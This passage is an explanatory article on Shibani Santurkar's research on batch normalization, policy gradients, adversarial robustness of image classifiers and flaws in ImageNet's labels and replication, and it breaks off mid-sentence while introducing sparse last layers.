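# Shibani Santurkar's research on model robustness and on whose opinions language models reflect

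## Who is Shibani Santurkar, and what did she find about how neural networks train?

Shibani Santurkar is a machine learning researcher who studies what trained models rely on and why the methods for training them work. She earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. Her first papers listed in the computer science bibliography dblp, published with Bipin Rajendran in 2014 and 2015, are about electronic circuits that imitate how the worm *C. elegans* follows chemical traces. She then did a PhD at MIT, advised by Aleksander Madry and Nir Shavit, and finished in 2021 with the thesis *Machine Learning Beyond Accuracy*. By then she had also interned at Google Brain and at the AI company Vicarious.

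After MIT, she was a postdoc at Stanford with Tatsunori Hashimoto, Percy Liang and Tengyu Ma, and then joined OpenAI. *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?* (2024) cites her as a co-author of OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023). The last dated record of her job is OpenAI's page for her talk *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, which described her as a researcher there in September 2023. She may still work there, but her undated website puts the Stanford post in the past tense and names no current employer. Almost all of her research is joint, and her site marks as many as five people on one paper as equal contributors, so the findings below are group work.

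### Some basic terms

Most of the MIT papers concern classifiers, which are models that assign each input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. These classifiers are neural networks, which are stacks of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights and passes the results on. Training means adjusting the weights. A loss function turns the network's errors on a batch of examples into one number, the loss. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The training program moves all the weights a small step against the gradient and repeats this many thousands of times. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

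Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Even a classifier with high standard accuracy often does worse under distribution shift, when the data it meets later differs from the data it trained on. It can also mislabel adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that people often cannot see the change. In several papers at MIT, Santurkar studied why adversarial examples cause these errors. She later studied language models, which predict text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. Her work at Stanford included OpinionQA, a set of survey questions used to compare these probabilities with the US public's answers.

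### Two early papers on image generators

JPEG and similar formats apply the same hand-designed formula to every picture. Santurkar, Budden and Shavit (2017), in *Generative Compression*, replaced the formula with a generative model, a network that has learned to produce images of a certain kind. They first trained a decoder to turn short lists of numbers into realistic images, then trained an encoder to find the list from which the decoder could best rebuild a given picture. Only the list has to be sent. On small pictures of faces, shoes and outdoor scenes, the method gave better reconstructions than JPEG or JPEG2000 at about four times the compression. A separate classifier, 70.5% accurate on original pictures from CIFAR-10 (a standard set of tiny images in ten classes), still scored 55.0% after 39-fold compression by the new method, against 37.5% after 14-fold compression by JPEG2000.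 JPEG was not designed for pictures this small, however, so the comparison favors the new method. The method also tolerated transmission errors, and image quality fell by only about 1 decibel when one bit in a hundred was wrong. The idea has lasted, and *Deep Generative Modeling Reshapes Compression and Transmission* (2024) describes compression at the most extreme rates, typically below 0.02 bits per pixel, as relying heavily on generative models.

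The decoder in that system came from a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. These images can be realistic but lack variety. Santurkar, Schmidt and Madry (2017), in *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions*, used classifiers to measure that variety. They trained GANs on equal numbers of pictures from each class, then used an ordinary classifier to count how many images of each class the GANs produced. All five GANs in the study produced some classes more often than others, a failure called mode collapse, and on a five-class set of scenes some classes almost vanished. In a second test, they trained one GAN per class, trained a new classifier only on the generated pictures, and tested it on real ones. It did about as well as a classifier trained on a hundredth of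 the real data, or even less. Covariate shift means that the mix of images changes while the link between image and label stays the same.

### Why batch normalization works

Covariate shift was also part of the accepted explanation of batch normalization, a technique that most deep networks used by default in 2018. After a layer, the technique takes each unit's outputs across the current batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies by a scale γ and adds an offset β, both of which the network learns. Networks with batch normalization train faster and can be trained with larger learning rates.

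Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, who introduced the technique in 2015, proposed that normalization helps by holding the mean and variance of each layer's inputs steady. Each layer learns from the outputs of earlier layers, which are also changing, so every update changes the distribution of inputs to the later layers. Ioffe and Szegedy called this internal covariate shift.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested that account in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (first subtitled "No, It Is Not About Internal Covariate Shift") by making the layer inputs unstable again. They trained three versions of a standard image classifier on CIFAR-10: one plain, one with batch normalization, and one with batch normalization followed by random noise. The noise had a non-zero mean and a variance other than one, and its distribution changed at every training step, so each layer's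 inputs kept shifting. If steady inputs were what mattered, the noisy version should have trained badly, but it trained almost as well as the ordinary normalized network and much better than the plain one, even though its layer inputs were less stable than the plain network's. Adding the same noise to the plain network stopped it from training at all. This last comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because each later normalization step can remove some of the noise and the plain network has no such step.

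They also tried a definition of internal covariate shift more closely tied to training, which measures how much a layer's gradient changes once all the layers before it have updated. By this measure, normalized networks often had more shift. In a 25-layer network with only linear layers, the version without normalization showed almost no shift throughout training. In the normalized version, the gradients before and after the update were almost unrelated, yet it trained far better.

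The group proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss smoother. In a plain network, the loss has kinks, flat stretches and sharp drops as the weights change, so a gradient is a good guide only for a very short step. Santurkar and colleagues measured how much the gradient changed as they moved from a given point in the gradient's direction. Early in training, it changed by close to two orders of magnitude less in the normalized network. A gradient that stays accurate over a longer distance allows bigger steps. Other ways of rescaling a layer's outputs smoothed the loss and sped up training about as much, although layer inputs drifted more with these methods than in a plain network.

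The group proved a version of the claim as well. Take one unit, and let y be its outputs across a batch of m examples, σ the standard deviation of those outputs and ŷ their normalized values. Write L for the loss of the plain network and L_BN for the loss of the same network with one normalization step added. Then, for gradients with respect to y,

‖∇L_BN‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) · ( ‖∇L‖² − (1/m)·⟨1, ∇L⟩² − (1/m)·⟨∇L, ŷ⟩² )

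A smaller gradient means the loss changes more slowly. The first subtracted term is the part of the gradient that would move all of the unit's outputs up or down together, and the second is the part that would stretch them. Normalization cancels both changes. Another theorem bounds the curvature in a similar way under mild conditions, and a further one extends the result from the outputs to the weights, in the worst case.

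The theorems cover only one normalization step after one linear layer at a single moment of training, and they hold γ and β constant. The bound isn't useful if γ is much larger than σ, though the group found that σ tends to be large in practice. The theorems don't give a training speed for a whole network or explain why the normalized classifier also did better on new images (83% against 80%). The evidence for smoothness is also weaker than the evidence against the old account. In the noise experiment, the group changed the supposed cause and the benefit remained, but for smoothness they mostly observed that it occurs alongside fast training.

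In *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization*, Kohler, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018) accepted the noise experiment as strong evidence against the internal covariate shift explanation. They proposed instead that normalization helps by separating the length of a layer's weights from their direction. In some simple settings, an algorithm that trains the two separately is provably faster.

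### How far policy gradients depart from their theory

The same MIT group, working with researchers from the investment firm Two Sigma, asked a similar question about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. They examined policy gradient methods, which have since grown in importance. In Latent Space's *State of Post-Training: From GPT-4.1 to 5.1* (2025), a podcast episode with the OpenAI researcher Josh McGrath, the two main kinds of reinforcement learning for language models are both described as policy gradient methods.

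A policy is a network that, given the state of the agent's surroundings, assigns a probability to each action the agent could take. The surroundings respond with a new state and a reward. Let θ be the policy's weights, τ one run of states and actions, and r(τ) the total reward of the run. The aim is to raise the average reward, and an old identity gives its gradient:

∇ E[r(τ)] = E[ ∇ log π(τ) · r(τ) ]

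Here π(τ) is the probability of the run under the policy, and the gradients are with respect to θ. The right-hand side is an average over runs, so a program can compute an estimate of it, called the policy gradient, by letting the agent act and then making the actions from well-rewarded runs more probable.

It is also very noisy, and modern algorithms add two remedies. A second network, the value function, predicts the reward to expect from each state, so that only actions that beat the prediction become more likely. The algorithm also maximizes a surrogate objective, an easier stand-in for the true reward that is reliable only close to the current policy, so each step has to stay inside a "trust region". Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) limits the average distance between the old and new action probabilities. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a successor that requires less computation,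 clips the ratio between them so that moving it far from one does not improve the objective.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, checked each of these parts on simulated robots that learn to walk or hop. Standard code estimates the gradient from about 2,000 state-action pairs. On the hardest task, a humanoid, the group computed a near-exact gradient from ten million pairs and compared its direction with that of the standard estimate. The two agreed poorly, and the agreement worsened as training went on. The correlation was sometimes zero or negative, yet the agents kept improving.

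The value function matched its training targets well, but those targets were built partly from its own earlier predictions. Its estimates of the rewards that agents went on to collect were off by about 50%. It reduced the noise in the gradient only slightly, and far less than an accurate value function would have. Yet agents trained without a value function ended with almost ten times less reward, a gap that is hard to explain by such a small reduction in noise.

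Early in training, the surrogate objective and the true reward rose together. Later, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. When the group used several orders of magnitude more samples, the mismatch mostly went away for TRPO but not for PPO, so noise alone cannot explain the mismatch in PPO.

*Towards Combining On-Off-Policy Methods for Real-World Applications* (2019) summarises the same findings and adds that policy gradient methods still train working policies. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a gradient estimate weakly correlated with the true gradient can still provide a useful signal over many steps. They criticise the theory because it does not predict how the algorithms behave, but unlike the batch normalization paper, theirs does not offer another explanation.

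### What made PPO better than TRPO

PPO earned higher rewards than TRPO, and most researchers credited its clipping. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine other changes in the standard PPO code that the original PPO paper barely describes or leaves out. For example, the code divides rewards by a running standard deviation, normalizes what the agent observes, starts the networks from specially scaled weights and sometimes lowers the learning rate over time. None of these is part of the PPO algorithm itself, and a programmer could add most of them to TRPO.

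So the group did that. They ran both algorithms with and without the code-level changes, training at least 80 agents for each estimate, and added a version of PPO with no clipping. These are the average rewards on three simulated robots:

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, standard code | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without the code-level changes | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
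| TRPO | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| TRPO with code-level changes | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| PPO without clipping, with code-level changes | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |

Standard PPO outscores TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Without the code-level changes, PPO's lead disappears on Walker2d and shrinks to 99 points on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid. The changes therefore account for all of PPO's advantage on Walker2d, about four fifths on Hopper and three fifths on Humanoid. TRPO with the changes comfortably beats standard PPO on Humanoid.

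PPO's clipping is meant to limit the ratio between the new and old policies' action probabilities, but in practice the largest ratios regularly exceeded that limit. Each update starts with the two policies identical, so the ratio is one, the clip is inactive, and the first step is the same as it would be without clipping. The size of that step depends on the optimizer. The average distance between successive policies stayed small, but how it changed during training depended on whether the code-level changes were on.

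Some of the comparisons are biased in the group's favour, because they searched for the best combination of code-level changes for TRPO and for PPO without clipping but kept standard PPO at its published settings. Even so, PPO without clipping did much worse than standard PPO on Walker2d, so clipping may still help there. The main result rests on the comparison between PPO with and without the code-level changes, which does not have this problem. But the policies were tiny, with two hidden layers of 64 units each, and the relative effects of clipping and the code-level changes could be quite different in a large language model.

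## Why can tiny changes to an image fool an accurate classifier?

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Anyone who has a classifier's weights can also compute the gradient with respect to the pixels and use it to look for the small change to an image that raises the loss most. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps that raise the loss and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds a budget ε. The budget limits either the change to each pixel or the overall length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the worst change within the budget.

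In Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 92.20% standard accuracy. When an attack could move each pixel by 8/255 of its range, the network's robust accuracy was 0.00%. The main defense is adversarial training, which looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is an image, y its label, δ the change and L the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. Training this way takes much longer because the program computes new attacks before every weight update. With this method, the CIFAR-10 network reached 41.93% robust accuracy, but its standard accuracy fell to 79.57%. Santurkar and her colleagues wanted to know why robust accuracy stayed so low and why standard accuracy dropped.

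### Robust learning can need far more data

Part of the problem is overfitting. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a network that labelled nearly all its CIFAR-10 training images correctly even under attack. On new images, it labelled only 47% correctly under attack, compared with about 87% when the images were unaltered. The group suspected that the training set was too small for robust learning, and they proved that this can happen in a simple model.

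In the model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the input x is a list of d numbers equal to yθ* plus Gaussian noise. The vector θ* has length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. The noise in each entry has a standard deviation σ of up to a constant times d^(1/4), so the label is hard to predict from any single entry. One training example is still enough for 99% standard accuracy. The classifier multiplies that example by its label to get a vector w, then classifies each new input by the sign of its dot product with w. The signal adds up over the d entries to about d, while the noise mostly cancels.

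An adversary can stop the noise from cancelling by moving every entry of x by ε against the sign of the matching entry of w. This shifts the dot product by about εσd, mostly because of the noise left in w from the single training example. Averaging n examples divides that noise by √n, so the shift stays below the signal once n exceeds roughly ε²σ², which is about ε²√d at the highest noise level. If d is 10,000, √d is 100, so for a fixed ε the number of examples needed grows by a factor on the order of 100.

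Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, any algorithm's robust error is close to one half, no better than always giving the same answer. The proof covers only this kind of data. The group found that if every entry is instead +1 or −1, a classifier that first rounds each entry to the nearer value needs no more data than standard learning does. This may be why MNIST's handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly black or white, were much easier to defend than CIFAR-10.

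Not all the extra data needs labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split robust error into ordinary error and instability under small changes. Instability can be measured without labels, and they used unlabelled images to improve robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved that in some simple models, extra data makes adversarially trained classifiers fall further behind standard ones in accuracy on unaltered inputs.

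### A case where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras and colleagues built a model in which even unlimited data would not help. The label y is again +1 or −1. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses x₁, unless p is almost 1.

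Suppose an adversary can move each feature by 0.06, which is small compared with the noise in each one. Shifting all the weak features against the label changes the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the classifier is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same shift cannot change the sign of x₁, which is always +1 or −1.

The conflict affects every classifier on this data. Theorem 2.1 states that if standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then robust accuracy against an adversary with ε ≥ 2η is at most

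δp / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 19% robust accuracy. On 5% of unaltered inputs, x₁ is wrong and the weak features point the right way. A classifier with 1% total error can get at most a fifth of these wrong, so it must follow the weak features at least 80% of the time when the two disagree. After the attack, x₁ is right and the weak features point the wrong way on 95% of inputs. These look exactly like unaltered inputs from the other class on which x₁ is wrong, so the classifier gets at most a fifth of them right, which is 19% of all inputs. It could do better on the other 5% of attacked inputs only by making more of its allowed errors on unaltered inputs where x₁ is right, which would lower its robust accuracy overall.

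A classifier that uses only x₁ gets 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that when the weak features are slightly stronger, adversarial training produces a linear classifier that uses only x₁, while standard training produces one with more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. In an experiment with a linear classifier that told handwritten 5s from 7s, adversarial training likewise removed the weight from pixels only weakly correlated with the label.

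### Does the conflict exist in real images?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that standard image datasets don't force this trade-off. They measured the distance between images of different classes as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest such pair in CIFAR-10's training set was 0.212 apart. Attacks usually change each pixel by at most 0.031, so they could make two images identical only if the images were within 0.062 of each other. The other three datasets were separated too, apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

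If classes are separated in this way, a classifier that gives each input the label of the class with the closest possible image is both perfectly accurate and robust. In the model behind Theorem 2.1, the classes overlap because x₁ sometimes doesn't match the label and the normal distributions are unbounded. The theorem also assumes an adversary strong enough to shift each weak feature's mean to that of the other class. It therefore proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but doesn't show that they do for photographs of cats and dogs.

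However, proving that a good classifier exists does not show that it can be learned. The classifier in the proof depends on every image that each class could contain, and a training set holds only a sample. The networks that Yang and colleagues trained still showed the trade-off. On CIFAR-10, standard training gave 93.81% standard accuracy and no robustness, while their most robust network had 84.69% standard accuracy and 52.32% robust accuracy. They attributed much of the gap to overfitting, since adversarial training reached 99.84% accuracy on unaltered training images but 83.51% on test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, helped on both house numbers and CIFAR-10. These findings fit the sample-size result better than an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness.

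Tsipras and colleagues had written that even if a perfect classifier exists for a dataset, networks might still get their accuracy from brittle features, and robust training would then take those features away.

### Are adversarial examples made of real features?

The weak features in the model do predict the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that real images contain many such features and that networks learn them because they work. They defined a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes with labels +1 and −1:

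- f is useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.
- f is robust if it still correlates with the label after the worst allowed change, so that E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.
- f is useful but non-robust if it correlates with the label on unaltered images and an adversary can reverse that correlation.

In the earlier example, each weak feature has a correlation of 0.03 with the label, and an adversary can turn it into −0.03. The correlation of x₁ falls only from 0.90 to 0.84.

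To test the idea on CIFAR-10, the group first built a "robustified" training set. They took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, started from a different image picked at random. They then adjusted its pixels until the network's last layer before the output responded as it did to the original, and gave the result the original's label. Because the starting image had nothing to do with the label, features that the robust network ignored should no longer predict it. As a control, they built another set in the same way from an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on both sets without any adversarial training and tested them on normal CIFAR-10 images. Here ε limits the overall length of the change:

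| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the training data made a standard network much more robust, although at the larger perturbation budget it gained well under half the robustness that adversarial training achieves. Networks with a different architecture from the one used to build the dataset also became more robust, so the images did not just encode one network's weights.

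The other training set looks mislabelled. The group changed each image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class t, then labelled it t. A picture that people would still clearly see as a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images. When they picked t at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

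In the random version, small changes can also add a little robust information about t. The group therefore made a harder version in which t was always the next class in the list. The visible content of each picture then points consistently to the wrong answer, so a network that learned from it would mislabel normal images. The network trained on this version still scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the invisible changes that also holds for ordinary photographs. This result is the best evidence that non-robust features are real.

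The same idea would explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both have learned similar features from similar data. The group trained five architectures on the mislabelled set, and those that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

### Nakkiran's counterexample

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, one of several responses to the paper published in the online journal *Distill*, Nakkiran (2019) made adversarial examples that contain no useful features. He searched for changes that pushed one network toward the wrong class while ten others, trained separately, kept giving the right answer. When the overall length of the change was limited, this attack fooled its target 99.3% of the time but carried over to a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time. Ordinary PGD attacks carried over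 82.5% of the time.

Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelling experiment. When the images were altered with PGD, the new network scored 33.2% on correctly labelled test images. When they were altered with his attack, it scored 2.8% and gave the shifted label 70.8% of the time. It had therefore learned from the visible content rather than from the small changes.

He also showed that a network can become fragile on data with no fragile features. The images were all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier could resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but a network trained until it fitted the wrong labels failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. He also objected to the formal definition of non-robust features, because under it every dataset has them.

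Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that some do, so fixing flaws such as overfitting will not get rid of adversarial examples. They added that Nakkiran's examples support their account of transfer, because those examples had no useful features and also failed to fool other networks. The reply is sound, but it defends a narrower claim than the original paper's title makes. The experiments establish that standard attacks exploit useful features but don't measure how much of a network's fragility comes from those features.

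A later paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), questioned how useful non-robust features are by testing them in self-supervised learning, where networks learn from images without labels. Robust features worked nearly as well there as the original images, but non-robust features were hardly usable. They may therefore be shortcuts that help only when a network trains on labels. The CIFAR-10 result would still hold, because it was about labelled training, but non-robust features now look less like general facts about what an image shows.

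### Superposition as another explanation

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explained the same results by how networks store features. A layer with n units has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, the layer represents more than n features, so some directions overlap and activating one feature slightly activates others. This does little harm on normal images, where few features are active at once, but an adversary can change many features slightly so that their small effects on a target add up. On this account, the mislabelled training set works because the changes contain mixtures of features that the network uses. This is compatible with the findings of Ilyas and colleagues, but it attributes the fragility to how the network stores features rather than to the features themselves.

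Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition directly in toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units. Increasing superposition made the networks more fragile, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis then studied versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, that had been adversarially trained to different strengths. Because nobody can count a real network's features directly, they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of more robust networks more accurately.

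This suggests that adversarial training reduces superposition in a real network, but it does not show that superposition made the network fragile, because the researchers could not change superposition directly and test whether robustness changed too. The measure is also indirect. Adversarial training might instead make a network discard information, which would leave less for the autoencoder to rebuild.

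Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the idea further in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They used toy networks whose classes either had enough room to stay separate or had to overlap. In 1,000 attempts, they found no adversarial examples when the classes had enough room. When the classes overlapped, the attacks closely followed the direction the theory predicted.

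Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, a more modern kind of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the output. On CIFAR-10, the overlap between classes correlated strongly with how attacks affected the other classes when that layer had two units (0.89), but weakly when it had ten, one per class (0.16). They concluded that superposition is enough to cause fragility but is not the only cause.

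Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to combine the two accounts. He gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training made it drop exactly the 70 weak ones. If real networks do the same, adversarial training reduces superposition by removing non-robust features. But he had made those features non-robust by making them weak, so his setup partly determined the result. His network also reconstructed its inputs rather than classifying them.

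### What robust classifiers are good for

Adversarially trained networks have uses beyond resisting attacks. People ignore tiny pixel changes, so a network trained to ignore them should respond to images more as people do. Tsipras and colleagues plotted how strongly each pixel affected the loss. The plots looked like noise for standard networks, but for robust ones they traced edges and other visible parts of the object. When the group allowed much larger changes than in training, attacks on a standard network still produced noisy-looking images, while attacks on a robust one often produced images that looked like another class. Blending the original with the altered image gave a smooth transition between the two classes, which until then had mostly required generative models such as GANs.

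The group built on this in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). They started from an image or noise and changed the pixels to raise a robust classifier's score for a chosen class. Variations on this procedure let one classifier generate pictures, fill in missing regions, sharpen blurry images and turn one kind of object into another.

Reiichiro Nakano found that style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of another picture, also worked much better with a robust ResNet than with a standard one. VGG, an older network, was already known to be good at style transfer. Engstrom and colleagues found that its first few layers were almost as robust as the robust ResNet's, but they did not claim that this fully explained VGG's success.

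Madry's group at MIT, MadryLab, released much of this work as "robustness", a Python library for training classifiers, attacking them and editing images with them. The group also published its robust ImageNet models, including the ResNet18 networks that Gorton and Lewis studied in 2025.

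## How can the flaws of image datasets and classifiers be found and corrected?

Classifiers also make mistakes on ordinary photographs that no adversary has altered. Some of these mistakes come from the classifier and others from the dataset used to train and test it. For most of the 2010s that dataset was ImageNet, which has over 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories. Researchers usually use a subset of about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, which was the basis of a yearly contest. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the winning error rates, which fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, when the organizers retired the classification track. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the classifier's five best guesses. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the contest effectively served as the measure of progress in image classification.

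### What is wrong with ImageNet's labels

ImageNet's creators typed the name of each class into image search engines, so every picture had a proposed label. They then showed online workers a grid of pictures for one class and asked them to select all that contained the object. The workers never saw the other classes. A worker who doesn't know that ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier can easily approve a picture of the wrong one.

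In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) had people relabel 10,000 of the test images, ten per class. People can't choose among 1,000 classes at once, so the group collected about 14 possible labels for each image from the predictions of ten classifiers and the original label. Workers judged these one at a time, which usually left fewer than five. New workers then saw the remaining labels side by side, picked one for each distinct object and said which object was the main one.

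More than a fifth of the images contained objects from at least two classes, and classifiers scored about ten percentage points lower on these images than they did overall. When the group accepted the label of any object in the picture, the gap almost vanished, which means many of the apparent errors were correct answers about a different object.

In 650 of the 2,156 images with several objects, most workers chose a main object other than the one in the ImageNet label. Classifiers still gave the ImageNet label far more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. For example, a picture labelled "pickelhaube" (a spiked helmet) may mostly show a military uniform. A classifier can learn that uniforms often appear in pictures with that label, which raises its score but may not help it classify pictures from other sources.

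Other labels were doubtful even when the image had only one object. For nearly 40% of the images, workers who judged labels one at a time approved some other label at least as often as the original. Some pairs of classes, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle", overlap in meaning, and no classifier could tell the worst pairs apart much better than chance. By 2020, workers were almost as likely to accept the best classifiers' answers as the ImageNet labels. But these workers were not experts, so their approval can't show whether a classifier has identified a terrier's breed correctly.

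In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the test images with a different procedure and found that recent classifiers had improved much less than the original labels suggested. The two findings are compatible, because the original labels can make classifiers look worse than they are and still exaggerate progress if newer classifiers are better at matching the labels' quirks.

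### Why a copy of ImageNet was harder than the original

Another way to check for such quirks is to collect a new test set by the same method. Benjamin Recht and colleagues did this in 2019 with ImageNet-v2, and classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original. Recht's group had tried to make the new images as easy to recognize as the old ones by matching the two sets on selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that an image showed the labelled object.

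In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the matching, which they explained with two piles of coins. Coins in one pile always land heads, and coins in the other are fair. If someone flips every coin ten times and removes any fair coin that landed tails, the coins left in both piles have identical records. But on the next flips, the fair coins will land heads only half the time.

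The new images came from a pool of pictures from the photo site Flickr that was worse on average than ImageNet, which its creators had already filtered. With only about ten workers judging each image, some poor pictures got high scores by luck, and these were more common in the Flickr pool. The group worked out the effect in a simple model in which beta distributions with parameters (α, β) and (α + 1, β) describe the true selection frequencies of the pool and of ImageNet. With n workers per image, the matched set is a mixture:

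n / (n + α + β) · (ImageNet) + (α + β) / (n + α + β) · (unfiltered pool)

If α = β = 2 and n = 10 workers, 29% of the matched set is no better than the unfiltered pool. Using more workers reduces this share, but never to zero.

The group then had 40 workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-v2, although Recht's group had measured 71% and 73%. Correcting for the difference and for the remaining noise reduced the accuracy drop from 11.7 percentage points to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. That estimate depends on a statistical model of the true frequencies, but a different correction gave a similar result, 4.6 points. The group also reproduced the effect with the original workers' data, where using five workers per image instead of ten widened the drop from 12 to 14 points. Most of the drop therefore came from how the test set was built.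 The rest may be real distribution shift, overfitting to the old test set or bias that the statistical model doesn't account for.

### Tests that isolate one kind of failure

ImageNet-v2 shows how hard it is to collect new data that differs from the old in only one way. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) avoids the problem by rearranging ImageNet. The paper groups the existing classes into broader ones, such as "dog", then puts some of each one's subclasses in the training set and the rest in the test set. A classifier might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognize Dalmatians as dogs.

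ImageNet's classes already belong to WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. But WordNet groups umbrellas with roofs because both are "coverings". Santurkar's group rearranged the hierarchy by appearance and built four tests from it. One has 17 broad classes of living things, such as "ape" and "bear", with four subclasses each.

Accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases when the subclasses changed. People did only slightly worse on the new subclasses, even though they saw example images without the groups' names. On the same two-way choices, the best network was more accurate than people on familiar subclasses but less accurate on new ones. Adversarial training helped by at most a few percentage points. Retraining only a network's last layer on the new subclasses recovered much of the lost accuracy, so the earlier layers had learned many of the features needed.

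BREEDS measures a failure but doesn't show which visual detail caused it. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built software that renders a three-dimensional object in a scene and changes its background, angle, size or texture, one at a time or together. They tested a standard ImageNet classifier on 16 kinds of object. When they gave objects the skin of a zebra, a crocodile or another animal, the classifier's accuracy on images it had previously classified correctly fell by 90–95%, and its answer usually matched the texture better than the shape.

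A classifier's failure on a rendered image could be caused by a flaw in the rendering, so the group also checked some failures with real photographs. They varied the position and angle of objects in a digital copy of a studio, picked five successes and five failures for each object, and recreated those scenes in the real studio. The classifier's result on the photograph, right or wrong, matched its result on the rendering 85% of the time. Because half the chosen renderings were failures, unrelated results would have matched about 50% of the time. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as hammers, whose reflections are hard to simulate.

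### Making the last layer readable

These tests treat the classifier as a sealed box. Inside, the last layer adds up the features that earlier layers computed, with a separate weight for each feature and class. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, each class has 2,048 such weights, too many for anyone to inspect. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the features and refitted only this layer, with a penalty on its weights β:

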